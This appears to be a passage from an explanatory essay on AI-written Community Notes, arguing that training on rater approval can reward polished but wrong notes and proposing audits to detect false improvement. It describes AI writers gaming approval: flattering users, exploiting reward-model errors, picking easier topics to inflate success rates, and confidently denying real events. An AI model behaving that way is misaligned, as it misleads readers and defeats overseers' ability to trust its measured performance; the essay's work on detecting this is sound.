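Only about one message in a thousand initially received a heart, so a 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. That is weak evidence of what most users thought. The study also didn't measure whether the answers became less accurate. It does show that a reward can predict approval very well before training and still encourage the wrong behaviour once a model is trained to maximise it.

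The evidence from Community Notes is less direct. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used an AI system to check health notes. The system disagreed with human raters about the correctness of 14.0% of the notes that the raters had found helpful. The researchers examined 89 notes that the system considered relevant but incorrect. Common problems were claims that the sources didn't support, misread sources and overstated conclusions. The researchers suggest that raters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour.

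The AI checker also makes mistakes, so the 14.0% figure is not a reliable error rate. Miller and colleagues cite the expert audit of COVID-19 vaccine notes as evidence that Community Notes is accurate, but the audit sampled notes written before X admitted AI writers. There seems to be no comparable expert audit of the AI notes that X now publishes.

Such an audit would need to look for confident denials. In *World's First AI Community Note*, the developer nathanpmyoung reports that an early AI writer tended to say that something hadn't happened after only a little research. A note like that can be clear, neutral in tone and full of links, so raters may approve it unless they know about the event or search for it themselves.

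### Does bridging solve the problem?

Bridging reduces the reward for pleasing one side. It does much less about mistakes that both sides miss. Suppose an AI can choose among three drafts, and left-leaning raters make up 70% of the crowd. The last column gives the two camps equal weight, as a simple substitute for the note intercept:

| Draft | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average rating | Equal weight for each camp |
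|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but plain | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Slanted to the left | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Polished but wrong | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The slanted draft scores slightly higher than the accurate one under an ordinary average, but lower under bridging. The polished draft scores highest under both rules because raters in both camps believe it.

Similarly, bridging across a political divide is at best a remedy for partisan flattery. A chatbot that praises left-wing opinions to left-wing users would lose approval if right-wing users also judged those answers. But general praise for a user's questions or plans could please people on both sides, so bridging would not discourage it.

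Training on simulated raters adds another risk. If the reward model wrongly predicts that raters love long lists of links, the AI will produce such lists even if real raters dislike them. Low ratings from real raters would soon expose this error, but real ratings would not expose an error that the raters share.

### Which checks would reveal a false improvement?

An audit would test directly whether approval had risen without a rise in accuracy. Experts would judge the accuracy of random samples of notes from before and after the AI was optimised, without knowing which were which or how raters had scored them. The samples should include unpublished notes, since rewarding approval might also discourage accurate notes on contested subjects.

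If 3% of notes contained an error before the change and 6% did afterwards, researchers would need to audit about 750 notes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The vaccine audit covered 205 notes.

Scoring AI writers on a fixed mix of topics would expose gains that come only from choosing easier subjects. In the immigration and scams example, weighting the two topics equally would give a success rate of 17% both before and after the AI changed its habits, provided it still had to write some notes about immigration. Giving competing writers the same posts at the same time would be stricter, because it would also remove differences in visibility and timing. Miller and colleagues say they are working on a more direct way to compare AI writers.

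Researchers could also set aside a group of raters whose past judgements were not used in training. If an AI's predicted score rose but its ratings from this group did not, it would probably have learned to exploit the reward model. Equally high ratings from this group would rule out that problem, but these raters may be just as easily persuaded as the others.

Li and colleagues suggest having one AI criticise a note and another defend it, so that raters can see possible flaws before they decide. An experiment could show the note and this exchange to a random half of the raters, and only the note to the rest. If the exchange lowered approval much more for inaccurate notes than for accurate ones, the original ratings had depended partly on raters missing errors that they could recognise when pointed out.
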